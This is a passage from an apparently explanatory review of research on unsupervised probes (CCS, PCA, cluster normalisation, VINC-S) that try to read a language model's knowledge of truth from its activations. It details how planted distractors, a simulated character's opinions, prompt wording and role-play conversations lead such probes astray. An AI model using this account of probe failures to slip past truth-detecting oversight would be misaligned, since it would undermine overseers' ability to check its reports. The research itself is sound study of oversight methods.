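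On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes were less accurate with the default prompt than with the literal and professor prompts, and the difference was largest for the PCA probe and k-means. In the PCA plots, true and false items formed no visible groups with the default prompt but began to separate with the other two. The literal prompt improved accuracy without mentioning a professor, so the improvement doesn't depend on including a character in the prompt.

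The paper is inconsistent about its other two models, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL. The main text describes the differences between prompts as less systematic, but a figure caption describes the pattern as the same in all models. The T5-11B results don't show which description is right, because the probes mostly performed at chance with every prompt. On T5-FLAN-XXL, k-means did clearly better with the professor prompt. The effect seems clear on Chinchilla and partial on T5-FLAN-XXL.

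Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-2, reading the activations at several layers. Accuracy on TruthfulQA varied so much between probes that they drew no conclusion. They had also looked through the questions by hand and found many of them ambiguous. They therefore switched to CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions, and kept the three kinds of prompt. The results for Mistral-7B were much clearer:

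| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA probe | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS, average | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Supervised ceiling | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B's direct answers | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The instructions raised the PCA probe's accuracy from 15 points below the ceiling to 2 points below. With the default prompt, asking the model directly would have been more accurate than using either probe, but with the professor prompt it would have been less accurate.

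### Should the wording matter?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe that detected knowledge should give the same answer whatever the instructions, because a goldfish's memory doesn't depend on whether someone has asked for a literal answer. They also point out that nobody has a principled way to choose the prompt. The researchers know which one worked best only because they had labels.

One could object that the instructions are relevant because they specify what "true" means. "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" is false as a claim about the real world, but it is the expected answer in a quiz about superstitions. A model trained to predict text has to handle both contexts, and the default prompt doesn't specify which one applies. An instruction to avoid myths makes the real-world standard, which the labels use, much more likely. If the model then represents the statement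 differently, the probe's output should change too. Laurito and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that this experiment had no distracting feature to remove and that the prompt changed the knowledge feature itself.

The table doesn't fit this explanation very well. The supervised ceiling was 0.81 with all three prompts, so a linear probe could extract the correct answers just as well without the instructions. Mistral-7B's own answers didn't become more accurate either, and those of the other two models didn't improve consistently. Llama-3-8B was less accurate with the literal prompt (0.64) than with the default (0.69), but more accurate with the professor prompt (0.72). Phi-2 scored 0.59 with the literal prompt and 0.54 with each of the others.

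On Mistral-7B, the instructions helped only the methods that had to find the truth without labels. The PCA plots look similar for all three prompts, but the division between true and false lies slightly closer to the direction of greatest variance with the literal and professor prompts. The instructions may therefore have helped these methods by making the truth more prominent, without making it easier to find with labels.

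The constant ceiling isn't conclusive, though, because the researchers trained a separate supervised probe for each prompt, and those probes may have used different directions. With the default prompt, the most prominent direction could represent what people commonly believe, while a supervised probe would still use the labels to find the less prominent direction for what is literally true. One could check this by training an unsupervised probe with the professor prompt and applying it to activations from the default prompt. An accuracy near 0.79 would show that the same direction was present with the default prompt but unsupervised training didn't find it. A much lower accuracy would suggest that the instructions changed how the model represents truth.

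Farquhar and colleagues found no major difference between training on a single template and training on several at once on their three main datasets. Burns and colleagues had used several for each dataset, which might be expected to reduce the dependence on wording. A single template was slightly worse on BoolQ for Chinchilla and T5-11B. On film reviews, it was slightly better for Chinchilla and gave more consistent results across seeds. Farquhar and colleagues didn't report this comparison for TruthfulQA, where the wording mattered most.

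### The same distractors in other models

The three planted distractors had different effects in different models. The following table covers probes with whole-set normalisation.

| Model | Random word | Alice's stated opinion | Alice's anti-capitalist habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-70B | Probes often follow the word on film reviews | Probes follow Alice | Almost half of the CCS probes follow Alice |
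| T5-11B | Similar to Chinchilla on film reviews and BoolQ, but less accurate | Probes follow Alice | Probes seem to detect companies |
| T5-FLAN-XXL | More resistant, but some CCS probes follow the word | Probes often follow Alice after five mentions | Probes mostly give the correct topic |
| Mistral-7B | Probes follow the word | Most CCS probes are near chance on the review | Most probes give the correct topic |

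The stated opinion was the most reliable distractor in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The unsupervised methods usually found Alice's view in all three models and on all three datasets. This included DBpedia, the topic classification dataset on which "Banana" and "Shed" had not distracted the PCA probe.

The two T5 models offer the best evidence about instruction tuning, because Farquhar and colleagues describe T5-FLAN-XXL as an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B. The researchers took activations from the output of each model's encoder, the part that reads the text. The random words affected the results less on T5-FLAN-XXL, and so did Alice's opinion in the repetition test. Even when the text mentioned her opinion five times, the CCS probes on T5-FLAN-XXL gave different results depending on the random seed.

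Farquhar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the activations more robust, so that unsupervised methods can still recover knowledge when a distractor is present. A narrower explanation is that instruction tuning trains a model on tasks such as classifying reviews, which makes the correct answer more prominent on those tasks. Only the first explanation gives a reason to expect the same robustness on questions unlike anything in the tuning data.

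T5-11B's probes failed on the anti-capitalist prompts in an unexpected way. CCS was much more accurate on texts about companies than on texts about other topics, where it was right about 60% of the time. A probe that tracked Alice's answers would have done worse on companies, since she gets those wrong. The results were much the same with the default prompt, in which she answers everything correctly.

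Farquhar and colleagues think the probes had mostly learned whether a text was about a company. A probe that chose "Company" whenever it was one of the two options, and otherwise guessed, would be right on every company text. On the other texts, "Company" would be the wrong option one time in thirteen, so the probe would be wrong those times and guess the rest of the time. Its accuracy on these texts would be about 46%, so the reported 60% suggests that the probes had also learned a little about the other topics.

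The even split between companies and other topics probably made "company" a prominent feature, and so introduced a distractor that the researchers hadn't intended.

On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high for all topics with both prompts. The direction of greatest variance separated the texts by correct choice, and the direction of second-greatest variance separated companies from everything else. Farquhar and colleagues think this order was largely luck. They suspect that repeating Alice's habit might reverse it, but left testing this for later work.

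### Six smaller models

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on Mistral-7B. They also repeated the random-word and stated-opinion experiments on five other models: Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B. All six models are far smaller than Chinchilla.

The random-word result replicated well. The accuracy of Mistral-7B's unsupervised probes on sentiment fell to near chance, and the researchers describe the results for the other models as comparable. This kind of distractor therefore works on models from several developers, including some much newer than Chinchilla.

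The effect of the stated opinion is harder to assess because the paper gives conflicting accounts of it for Mistral-7B. According to one passage, most CCS probes fell to random accuracy when the prompt contained Alice's opinion, but according to a later passage in the same section, her opinion influenced only a few of them. The figure's caption and the average CCS accuracy of 0.56 support the first account. The PCA probe reached 0.68, and the supervised ceiling was 0.85.

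Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different measures. A probe can fail to predict the sentiment without predicting Alice's opinion, so perhaps most of the probes failed on sentiment and only a few predicted her opinion instead. If every probe either matched the supervised ceiling or scored 0.50, an average of 0.56 would mean that only about one in six predicted the sentiment.

On this reading, the experiment reproduced the loss of accuracy on Mistral-7B but gave little evidence of capture. Her opinion probably still contributed to the loss, since accuracy largely recovered with cluster normalisation (covered in the next section). On the other models, Laurito and colleagues found that her opinion often interfered with the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

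They also asked the models for the sentiment directly, with and without Alice's opinion in the prompt:

| Model | Change when Alice's opinion is added | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | +0.14 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.01 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-6.9B | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 | −0.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.09 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

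Alice is right half the time, so a model that always copied her would score 0.50. Phi-3 clearly didn't copy her, and Phi-2 became more accurate when the prompt included her opinion. Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped, but only part of the way to 0.50. Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B were at chance with both prompts, so we can't tell from their scores whether they copied her.

These figures support the suggestion that probes follow Alice because the model predicts her view as the next answer, but the support is weak without Chinchilla's direct answers for comparison. In several of the smaller models, her view often wasn't the predicted answer, and the probes followed her less than they had on Chinchilla.

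### An effect that did not replicate

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result on any of the three models they tried. They give details for Mistral-7B, where most CCS probes still identified companies correctly with the anti-capitalist prompt. A few probes were near chance, and none had accuracy close to zero, which would have shown that the probe had learned Alice's answers. The PCA probe scored 1.00 on both companies and other topics.

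They think that model size is the most likely reason. Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B, and they argue that the smaller model doesn't represent Alice's opinion as cleanly as it represents the correct choice. But the models' direct answers show that Alice's habit affected them strongly:

| Texts | Prompt | Phi-2 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Default | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
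| Companies | Anti-capitalist | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Other topics | Default | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Other topics | Anti-capitalist | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

There are only two choices, so every wrong answer about a company is also Alice's answer. Llama-3-8B gave her answer for 83% of the company texts. Some of those answers may come from a more general tendency to give wrong answers, since Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B also got much worse on topics that Alice answers correctly. Phi-2 had less of this problem and usually gave Alice's answer for companies and the correct answer for everything else.

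Model size can therefore be only part of the explanation. These models did use something about Alice's habit in their answers, but it may not have been prominent in the activations the probes used. A direct answer depends on the activations just before the answer word, whereas the probes used activations from after the model had processed that word, three-quarters of the way through the network. The Chinchilla probes used activations from less than halfway through, so the two experiments differ in layer as well as model size.

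The failed replication includes one success for unsupervised probes. Mistral-7B's direct answers were right for 39% of the company texts, while a PCA probe trained without labels was right for all of them. Burns and colleagues had hoped for a probe that recovers the correct answer when the model's output is wrong. The result also counts against the idea that probes always follow the answer a model predicts will come next, since on Mistral-7B they mostly didn't.

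Some independent evidence suggests that model size matters. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* compares three sizes of Gemma 3, using supervised probes for factual truth. After role-play conversations, the probes' outputs on questions about the topic reversed in the 27- and 12-billion-parameter versions but changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version. The paper notes that this may reflect the smaller model's weaker grasp of the conversation rather than its size as such. Comparing different sizes of one model family, using unsupervised probes and the anti-capitalist prompt, would test the size explanation much more directly than comparing Chinchilla with Mistral-7B.

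### Layers and tokens

Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 for Chinchilla, but they also checked other layers and found that the results didn't depend much on the choice. With default prompts, the PCA probe and k-means did at least as well as CCS across the layers. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion once, the probes predicted her opinion at every layer tested.

Ordinary accuracy can depend much more strongly on the layer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained CCS probes on three benchmarks and found that accuracy varied significantly by layer. At the best layer for each benchmark, it was 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca (judgements of assistants' replies). The researchers chose these layers, and the better of the two possible signs, after seeing the accuracies. Someone without labels could not make those choices and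 would probably get a worse result.

In Schouten and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B, a difference of three layers reversed most of the answers. They trained CCS on science questions without supporting statements and tested it on questions with them. The probe was 71% accurate at layer 19 and 34% accurate at layer 22.

The choice of token also matters, and no position is best for every dataset. Schouten and Bloem compared activations at the answer word with activations at the full stop after it. Using the full stop raised the average accuracy of CCS on SNLI, a textual-inference dataset, from 71% to 85%, and results varied less between seeds. But it lowered accuracy from 100% to 91% on a dataset of comparisons, and from 59% to 48% on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event.

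### Irrelevant text before the question

A prompt may contain text that is irrelevant to the answer and identical in both halves of every pair. It would be useful to know whether such text disturbs unsupervised probes more than supervised ones.

Schouten and colleagues found that their truth probes responded even to irrelevant statements before a question, and they also measured how strong this response was. They divided the size of the change caused by irrelevant text, either an unrelated statement or random letters, by the size of the change caused by a relevant statement. For example, a statement about which hemisphere New York is in is relevant to a question about its seasons. A score of 0 is ideal, and a score of 1 means the irrelevant text had as much effect as the relevant statement.

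They scored CCS and two supervised probes, logistic regression and a simpler one that uses the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect statements. For Llama-2-7B on science questions, at the layer where each probe was most accurate, the scores were:

| Statements before the training questions? | Probe | Accuracy | Random letters | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
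| No | CCS | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| No | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| No | Difference of averages | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Yes | CCS | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Yes | Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Yes | Difference of averages | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Irrelevant text affected all three probes, and CCS was not consistently worse than the supervised ones. The training data made a larger difference than the choice of probe. Probes trained on questions preceded by relevant statements were less sensitive to irrelevant ones, and CCS also became much more accurate.

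These scores are relative, so they can make a probe look highly sensitive to distracting statements even when its output barely changes with any statement. When the probes were trained without statements, a relevant supporting statement raised the average output from 0.50 to 0.58 for CCS, but to 0.78 for logistic regression. A score near 1 therefore represents a much smaller shift in output for CCS than for logistic regression.

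Longer and more dramatic contexts did separate the two kinds of probe. The Gemma 3 experiments in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* used two pre-written conversations, presented to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it discusses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers then asked basic factual questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and questions about the conversation's topic.

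Supervised probes still separated true from false answers to the basic questions after both conversations. The CCS probes often did worse than chance on these questions, even though the researchers had kept only CCS probes that were at least 90% accurate without a conversation. Gemma 3 still answered 95% of the basic questions correctly, so asking it directly would have been far more reliable than using the CCS probes.

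On questions about a conversation's topic, both kinds of probe and the model itself tended to fail. The model's accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. The probes' reversed answers there may reflect the role that the model was playing, but that doesn't explain the reversals on the basic questions, which the model kept answering correctly. The CCS test covered only one layer of one model and two conversations, but the text that misled the probes was ordinary dialogue that nobody had designed to compete with the truth in the contrast pairs.

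## Can the distracting feature be removed before training?

Whole-set normalisation removes the answer word from the activations, but not the combination of the answer word with "Banana" or with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues try to remove that combination too by normalising within groups of similar examples. Their method, cluster normalisation, changes only how researchers prepare the activations, so it works with CCS, the PCA probe or any other method that trains on contrast pairs.

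### Group first, then centre

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the activations of both halves of each contrast pair, as usual.
2. Average the two halves of each pair to get a single vector, $\bar\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(x^+)+\phi(x^-)\big)$.
3. Sort these averages into groups with a clustering algorithm.
4. Within each group, centre and scale the "Yes" halves using that group's own mean and standard deviation, then do the same for the "No" halves.
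5. Train the probe on the result.

For the third step, Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds regions where many points lie close together. Unlike k-means, it doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, which is useful when nobody knows what distractors a dataset contains. They set the minimum group size to five pairs.

The four-term formula for "Banana" and "Shed" shows why this should work. The activation is $a\,v_{\text{answer}} + d\,v_{\text{word}} + ad\,v_{\text{xor}} + as\,v_{\text{truth}}$, where $a$ is +1 in one half of a pair and −1 in the other. Averaging the halves cancels every term that contains $a$:

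$$\bar\phi = d\,v_{\text{word}}$$

The averages therefore contain the added word but neither the answer word nor the truth, and they fall into a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group. In the "Banana" group, $d$ is always +1, so every "positive" half contains the same $v_{\text{xor}}$. If the group has equal numbers of good and bad reviews, the mean of its "positive" halves is $v_{\text{answer}} + v_{\text{word}} + v_{\text{xor}}$. Subtracting this leaves $s\,v_{\text{truth}}$. The "negative" halves are left with $-s\,v_{\text{truth}}$, so the difference between the halves is

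$$\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-) = 2s\,v_{\text{truth}}.$$

The XOR depends on both words across the whole dataset, but within a group it depends only on the answer word, so centring each group removes it. In the earlier example, where the distractor direction was twice as long as the truth direction, the pair differences were the four points $(\pm4, \pm2)$. The "Banana" pairs lie at $(4, 2)$ and $(4, -2)$, so centring moves them to $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. The "Shed" pairs move to the same two points. The differences then vary only along the truth direction, so that is the direction the PCA probe finds.

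This works only if the groups are quite pure. If a fraction $p$ of a group's reviews end in "Banana", centring reduces the distractor's variance to $4p(1-p)$ times its original size. If one group is 90% "Banana" and the other 90% "Shed", the distractor's variance in the example falls from 16 to 5.76. The truth's variance is only 4, so the PCA probe still learns the word. It switches to the truth only when the groups are more than about 93% pure.

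Even perfect grouping does not remove the $v_{\text{mix}}$ term, which represents the added word combined with the truth. The remaining difference is $2s(v_{\text{truth}} + v_{\text{mix}})$ for "Banana" reviews and $2s(v_{\text{truth}} - v_{\text{mix}})$ for "Shed" reviews. If $v_{\text{mix}}$ were longer than $v_{\text{truth}}$, the PCA probe would learn $v_{\text{mix}}$ instead of the truth.

### How much accuracy it restored

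Laurito and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, three-quarters of the way through the network, with these results:

| Experiment | Probe | Whole-set normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS, average | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA probe | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS, average | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
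| Alice's stated opinion | PCA probe | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

With random words, cluster normalisation closed 59% of the gap to the ceiling for CCS and 70% for the PCA probe. In the PCA plot, the direction of greatest variance now separated the reviews by sentiment. Asking Mistral-7B directly, using the prompt without a random word, would still have been more accurate (0.86).

The opinion experiment is harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues attribute the improvement in CCS to their method removing Alice's opinion. If it does, and if sentiment is the next most salient feature, the PCA probe should have improved too. CCS's score of 0.77 shows that sentiment was still available in the cluster-normalised activations, but evidently it wasn't the direction of greatest variance. Either some of Alice's opinion remained, or removing it exposed another salient feature that the PCA probe learned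 and CCS didn't.

The researchers applied cluster normalisation only to the training reviews. They normalised the test reviews in the ordinary way, because a probe should also work on new examples that don't belong to any of the groups found in training. This makes the test more demanding, since the test activations still contain the XOR of the added word and the answer word. A probe that has learned exactly $v_{\text{truth}}$ gives a test pair the score

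$$2s\,|v_{\text{truth}}|^2 + 2d\,v_{\text{xor}}\cdot v_{\text{truth}}.$$

The second term is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. If $v_{\text{xor}}$ is twice as long as $v_{\text{truth}}$ and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the two terms are equally large and cancel on half of the pairs. The probe could not have learned to avoid this from its training data, because cluster normalisation had already removed the distractor. A supervised probe trained with the distractor present can tilt its direction away from the distractor, which may partly explain why the ceiling is higher.

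On the other five models, cluster normalisation usually helped in the random-word experiment at all four layers tested. The gains were smaller in the experiment with Alice's opinion, where only Phi-2's probes did worse with cluster normalisation than without it. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may just be a less capable model.

Laurito and colleagues also tried their method on CommonClaim, the dataset of common misconceptions, which has no planted distractor. Accuracy changed by at most 0.01 with any of the three prompts, so the probes remained as sensitive to the wording as before. This fits the limits they set for the method, which they don't expect to separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

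### What if the groups follow the answer?

The derivation assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, though they think it holds in practice and say it may need further investigation.

For film reviews, it is unlikely to be literally true. The model reads the review before it reaches the answer word, so both halves of a pair can carry the sentiment of the review itself. The four-term formula leaves this out. Adding a term $s\,v_{\text{sentiment}}$ changes the pair average to

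$$\bar\phi = d\,v_{\text{word}} + s\,v_{\text{sentiment}}.$$

HDBSCAN has no information about which of these two features is the distractor. What remains for the probe depends on which one it uses to form the groups:

| Groups separate the reviews by | What remains in the pair differences |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | Added word and truth |
| Added word | Truth |
| Sentiment | Added word |
| Both | Neither |

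If a group contains only good reviews, every "positive" half in it is true, so centring removes the truth along with the answer word. The third row is the worst case, because cluster normalisation would remove the sentiment and leave "Banana" in place.

Rohin Shah had seen this difficulty with adding more normalisation, since the truth is also an XOR with the answer word. Cluster normalisation avoids it only if the distractor is prominent in the pair averages and the answer is not. A random word at the end of the text meets this condition about as well as any distractor could, because the researchers record the activations at that word.

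The results on Mistral-7B show that the groups there didn't mainly follow sentiment, or accuracy would have stayed near chance. The groups may still have partly followed it, which could explain some of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Researchers could check by counting the positive and negative reviews in each group. Very small groups would be unbalanced even by accident. In a group of five, the smallest size allowed, all the reviews would have the same sentiment about one time in sixteen.

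A distractor correlated with the truth causes a similar problem. Suppose it agrees with the right answer on 90% of questions, and HDBSCAN groups the questions perfectly by distractor. Then 90% of the questions in each group have the same answer, so centring each group removes 64% of the variance due to the truth. The planted distractors avoided this because the researchers assigned them at random.

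Centring may remove less information about truth from real activations than the algebra implies. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on solutions to school mathematics problems that were all incorrect, which resembles a group formed entirely by the answer. Centring should therefore have removed that information, but CCS and the PCA probe did about as well as with balanced training data, or better. When all the solutions were correct, both did significantly worse. Possibly the model represents some wrong solutions as more clearly wrong than others, and centring doesn't remove this variation.

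### A retest on mathematics problems

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on a harder task, using Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contains a mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution is more correct. One prompt in each contrast pair ends in "True" and the other in "False". The distractor is a statement that a professor gave a particular answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random.

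Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve the accuracy of either CCS or the PCA probe. Canavan and colleagues didn't run it on their other datasets, so the result covers one distractor on one model. But the method was designed for a setting much like this one, where a randomly assigned opinion competes with the truth.

The researchers don't investigate why it failed, but the derivation suggests a likely reason. Centring would cancel the professor's opinion only if the groups separated problems where the professor agrees with the first solution from those where the professor agrees with the second. Detecting that agreement requires comparing a number with two worked solutions, whereas "Banana" is a single word at the point where the researchers record the activations. The pair averages may well vary more with the subject of the problem or the length of the solutions. Each group would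 then contain both kinds of problem in roughly equal numbers, and centring would leave the distractor in place. If the groups had instead been split by which solution is correct, accuracy should have dropped rather than stayed the same.

A useful comparison would be to skip HDBSCAN and group the problems by the professor's actual choice, which the researchers know because they planted it. If accuracy recovered, the clustering would be the problem; otherwise, the problem would be the normalisation itself or how the model represents the answer.

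### Asking for the same answer in different words

Another approach adds a requirement that the truth satisfies but a distracting feature may not. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked on VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision), which requires a probe to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same statement.

The method takes several paraphrases of each statement and looks for the direction that maximises

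$$\alpha\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)\big] - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) - \gamma\,V_{\text{paraphrase}} + \delta\,V_{\text{labels}}.$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the projections of the two halves of a contrast pair, averaged over the paraphrases. The first two terms are the confidence and consistency parts of the PCA probe. $V_{\text{paraphrase}}$ measures how much the projections vary between paraphrases. If some labels are available, $V_{\text{labels}}$ rewards directions that separate true from false examples. The researchers choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$. A standard matrix calculation finds the best direction, so the result doesn't depend on a random seed.

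This would exclude "Banana" only if the paraphrases vary the word. If every version of a review ends in "Banana", the method has no reason to penalise it. If half end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", the penalty applies, but averaging over the versions would cancel the word even without it. Someone who knows to swap the word could also simply delete it. An opinion is harder to exclude, because rewording "Alice thinks it is positive" normally preserves her view.

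EleutherAI didn't test VINC-S on planted words. It used the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, again training probes on easy questions from Alice's prompts and testing them on harder questions from Bob's, where the models make systematic errors. Averaged over all layers, the results were close together:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VINC-S with the best weights | 0.648 |
| Supervised probe using the difference of averages | 0.630 |
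| PCA probe | 0.611 |

EleutherAI called the experimental side of the project largely unsuccessful, and concluded only that paraphrase invariance might be slightly useful. The best results came from settings that included the variance term and left out the consistency term. This surprised the researchers, who had suspected that variance wasn't useful because nothing about truth requires it. But the training prompts contained only Alice's correct answers, so they had no distracting feature that could vary more than truth. If the prompts had included the distractor "Banana", the variance term would have favoured the direction that represents that word.

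VINC-S also replaces ordinary centring with LEACE, which erases all the information a linear probe could use to identify the answer word. Like ordinary centring, LEACE leaves both the XOR and the truth in place, because in a balanced dataset neither one alone helps identify the answer word.

### Keeping every candidate direction

Schouten and Bloem aim to find all the directions that distinguish the halves of contrast pairs, whereas they describe cluster normalisation as eliminating the unwanted ones. A researcher can then read the examples with the most extreme values along each top-ranked direction and try to work out what it represents.

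They did this with COPA, the dataset about likely causes and effects, where CCS had mostly failed. The first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of thirty CCS seeds (68%). They could rule out the first direction by reading the examples, but they needed labels to confirm that the second tracked the truth.

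If researchers suspect a particular distractor, they can vary it. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city, with the correct or an incorrect country and with or without a negation. They then searched for directions along which the four versions differed but their sum varied little. In Llama-2-7B, the first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they would be true with any negation removed, and the third by whether they contained a negation. Negation had dominated Vicidomini's pair differences when both halves shared it, but here truth and negation had separate directions.

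The same design would work for "Banana" and "Shed", since each review can be written with both endings. Applying it to Alice's beliefs would require prompts in which her opinion changes while the facts stay the same, and someone would first have to suspect that her opinion matters.

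## Do harder tasks and newer methods show the same problem?

Cluster normalisation's failure on mathematics problems comes from a larger study, in which Canavan and colleagues tested many methods on tasks harder than judging film reviews. Some of these methods don't use probes, and some learn from labelled examples of an easier task. The tests described here use Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model without instruction tuning, which judges each claim without first writing out its reasoning.

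### A professor, punctuation and tense

The first tests use the same prompts as the retest of cluster normalisation, which claim that the first of two solutions to a GSM8K mathematics problem is more correct. The researchers add one of three distractors, which favours or marks one of the two solutions at random:

| Distractor | Change to the prompt | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
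| Endorsement | A sentence says that a professor gave the same answer as one solution | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | One solution has altered punctuation, such as exclamation marks for full stops | Stays within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

Always following the professor would lower accuracy to 50%, so a fall of 10 points can mean that a method follows the professor on only some of the problems. For example, if a method is 80% accurate without the endorsement and follows the professor on a fraction $f$ of the problems with it, its accuracy falls to $0.8(1-f) + 0.5f = 0.8 - 0.3f$. A fall of 10 points then means that it follows the professor on a third of the problems.

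Canavan and colleagues suggest that the endorsement lowers accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three distractors. But it is also the only one that would normally be evidence about the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B can't reliably check a solution without working through it, and in ordinary text a professor's answer is usually right, so even a method that perfectly extracted the model's best guess might favour the professor's answer. Attributing the answer to a random number generator would test this. The same number would still appear in the prompt but would no longer be evidence, so an equally large fall in accuracy would support the salience explanation.

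### Prompts, probes and mixtures

The study compares these methods:

| Method | Labels used for training | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | Asks the model directly and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" |
| Bootstrapped prompting | None | Puts the model's earlier answers into new prompts as worked examples |
| CCS and PCA probes | None | Search the activations of contrast pairs, as in the earlier experiments |
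| Easy-to-hard probe | Number comparisons | Learns to separate true from false on an easy task, then classifies the hard one |
| Mixed probe | Number comparisons | Minimises the CCS loss on the hard task plus a supervised loss on the easy one |
| Ensembles | None, or number comparisons | Add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes |

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) describes bootstrapping in more detail. The model first answers a batch of questions directly. The researchers then pick some of its answers, half "True" and half "False", and show them as worked examples before a new batch. The answers to that batch become the examples for the next round. Early answers that are mostly right make the task clearer when used as examples, but answers that mostly follow some other feature could teach the model to follow that feature more closely.

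Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to choose both the layer and the sign of each unsupervised probe, so the GSM8K results are probably better than the probes would achieve in practice. They took activations from the layer where CCS was most accurate on the unmodified GSM8K problems. But a layer that works well for mathematics may work poorly for political statements, which could lower the probes' scores in the other tests. The prompting methods don't require choosing a layer or a sign, so a poor choice of layer can't explain their failures.

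### Two features that are already in the text

For the other tests, Canavan and colleagues chose texts that already had two labelled features and asked about one feature at a time.

LIAR is a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. In the version used here, each statement has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. One prompt contains the claim that the statement is left-wing, and another the claim that it is factually correct. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, and its prompts contain either the claim that a comment is toxic or the claim that it is sexually explicit.

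| The prompt asks about | The methods mostly follow | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | Political leaning | None |
| Factual correctness | Political leaning | Ensembles of PCA probes |
| Toxicity | Toxicity | None reported |
| Sexual explicitness | Toxicity about as much as explicitness, or more | Bootstrapped prompting |

Comparing the two prompts shows that, for most methods, changing the question didn't reliably change which feature they followed. The good results on political leaning and toxicity don't show that the methods responded to the question, because a method that always sorted statements by political leaning would do very well when the question was about leaning and fail when it was about facts. The same goes for toxicity and sexual explicitness.

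These results are harder to dismiss as artificial than the results with "Banana" and "Shed", but the probes may have failed on political facts because Llama 3.1 8B never learned those facts. A statement's wording often reveals its political leaning, whereas checking its accuracy may require a budget figure or a voting record. No method can extract a figure the model hasn't learned, so leaning may be the only information left for a probe to detect. Only statements that a supervised probe can classify correctly provide evidence that an unsupervised probe learned leaning even though the model had encoded the answer.

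This problem mostly doesn't arise with Civil Comments, because a comment's text usually makes clear whether it is sexually explicit. But the result there is weaker, since some methods follow the two features about equally.

No method resisted both political leaning and toxicity. Ensembles of PCA probes resisted only political leaning, and bootstrapped prompting resisted only toxicity. Someone without labels would have no way to know which to use. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that bootstrapped prompting with the larger Llama 3.1 70B ended up classifying every liberal answer as correct on questions about political values, which have no factual answer.

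### Why easy labels don't rule out the distractor

On LIAR, the easy-to-hard probe's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness. This is surprising at first, because the probe doesn't search for a salient feature. It learns from correct labels on statements about which of two numbers is larger, and those statements have no political leaning.

The algebra from the earlier sections suggests how this could happen. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $l$ be +1 or −1 for its political leaning. If $\theta$ is the probe's direction, its score for a statement is roughly

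$$t\,(\theta\cdot v_{\text{truth}}) + l\,(\theta\cdot v_{\text{leaning}}).$$

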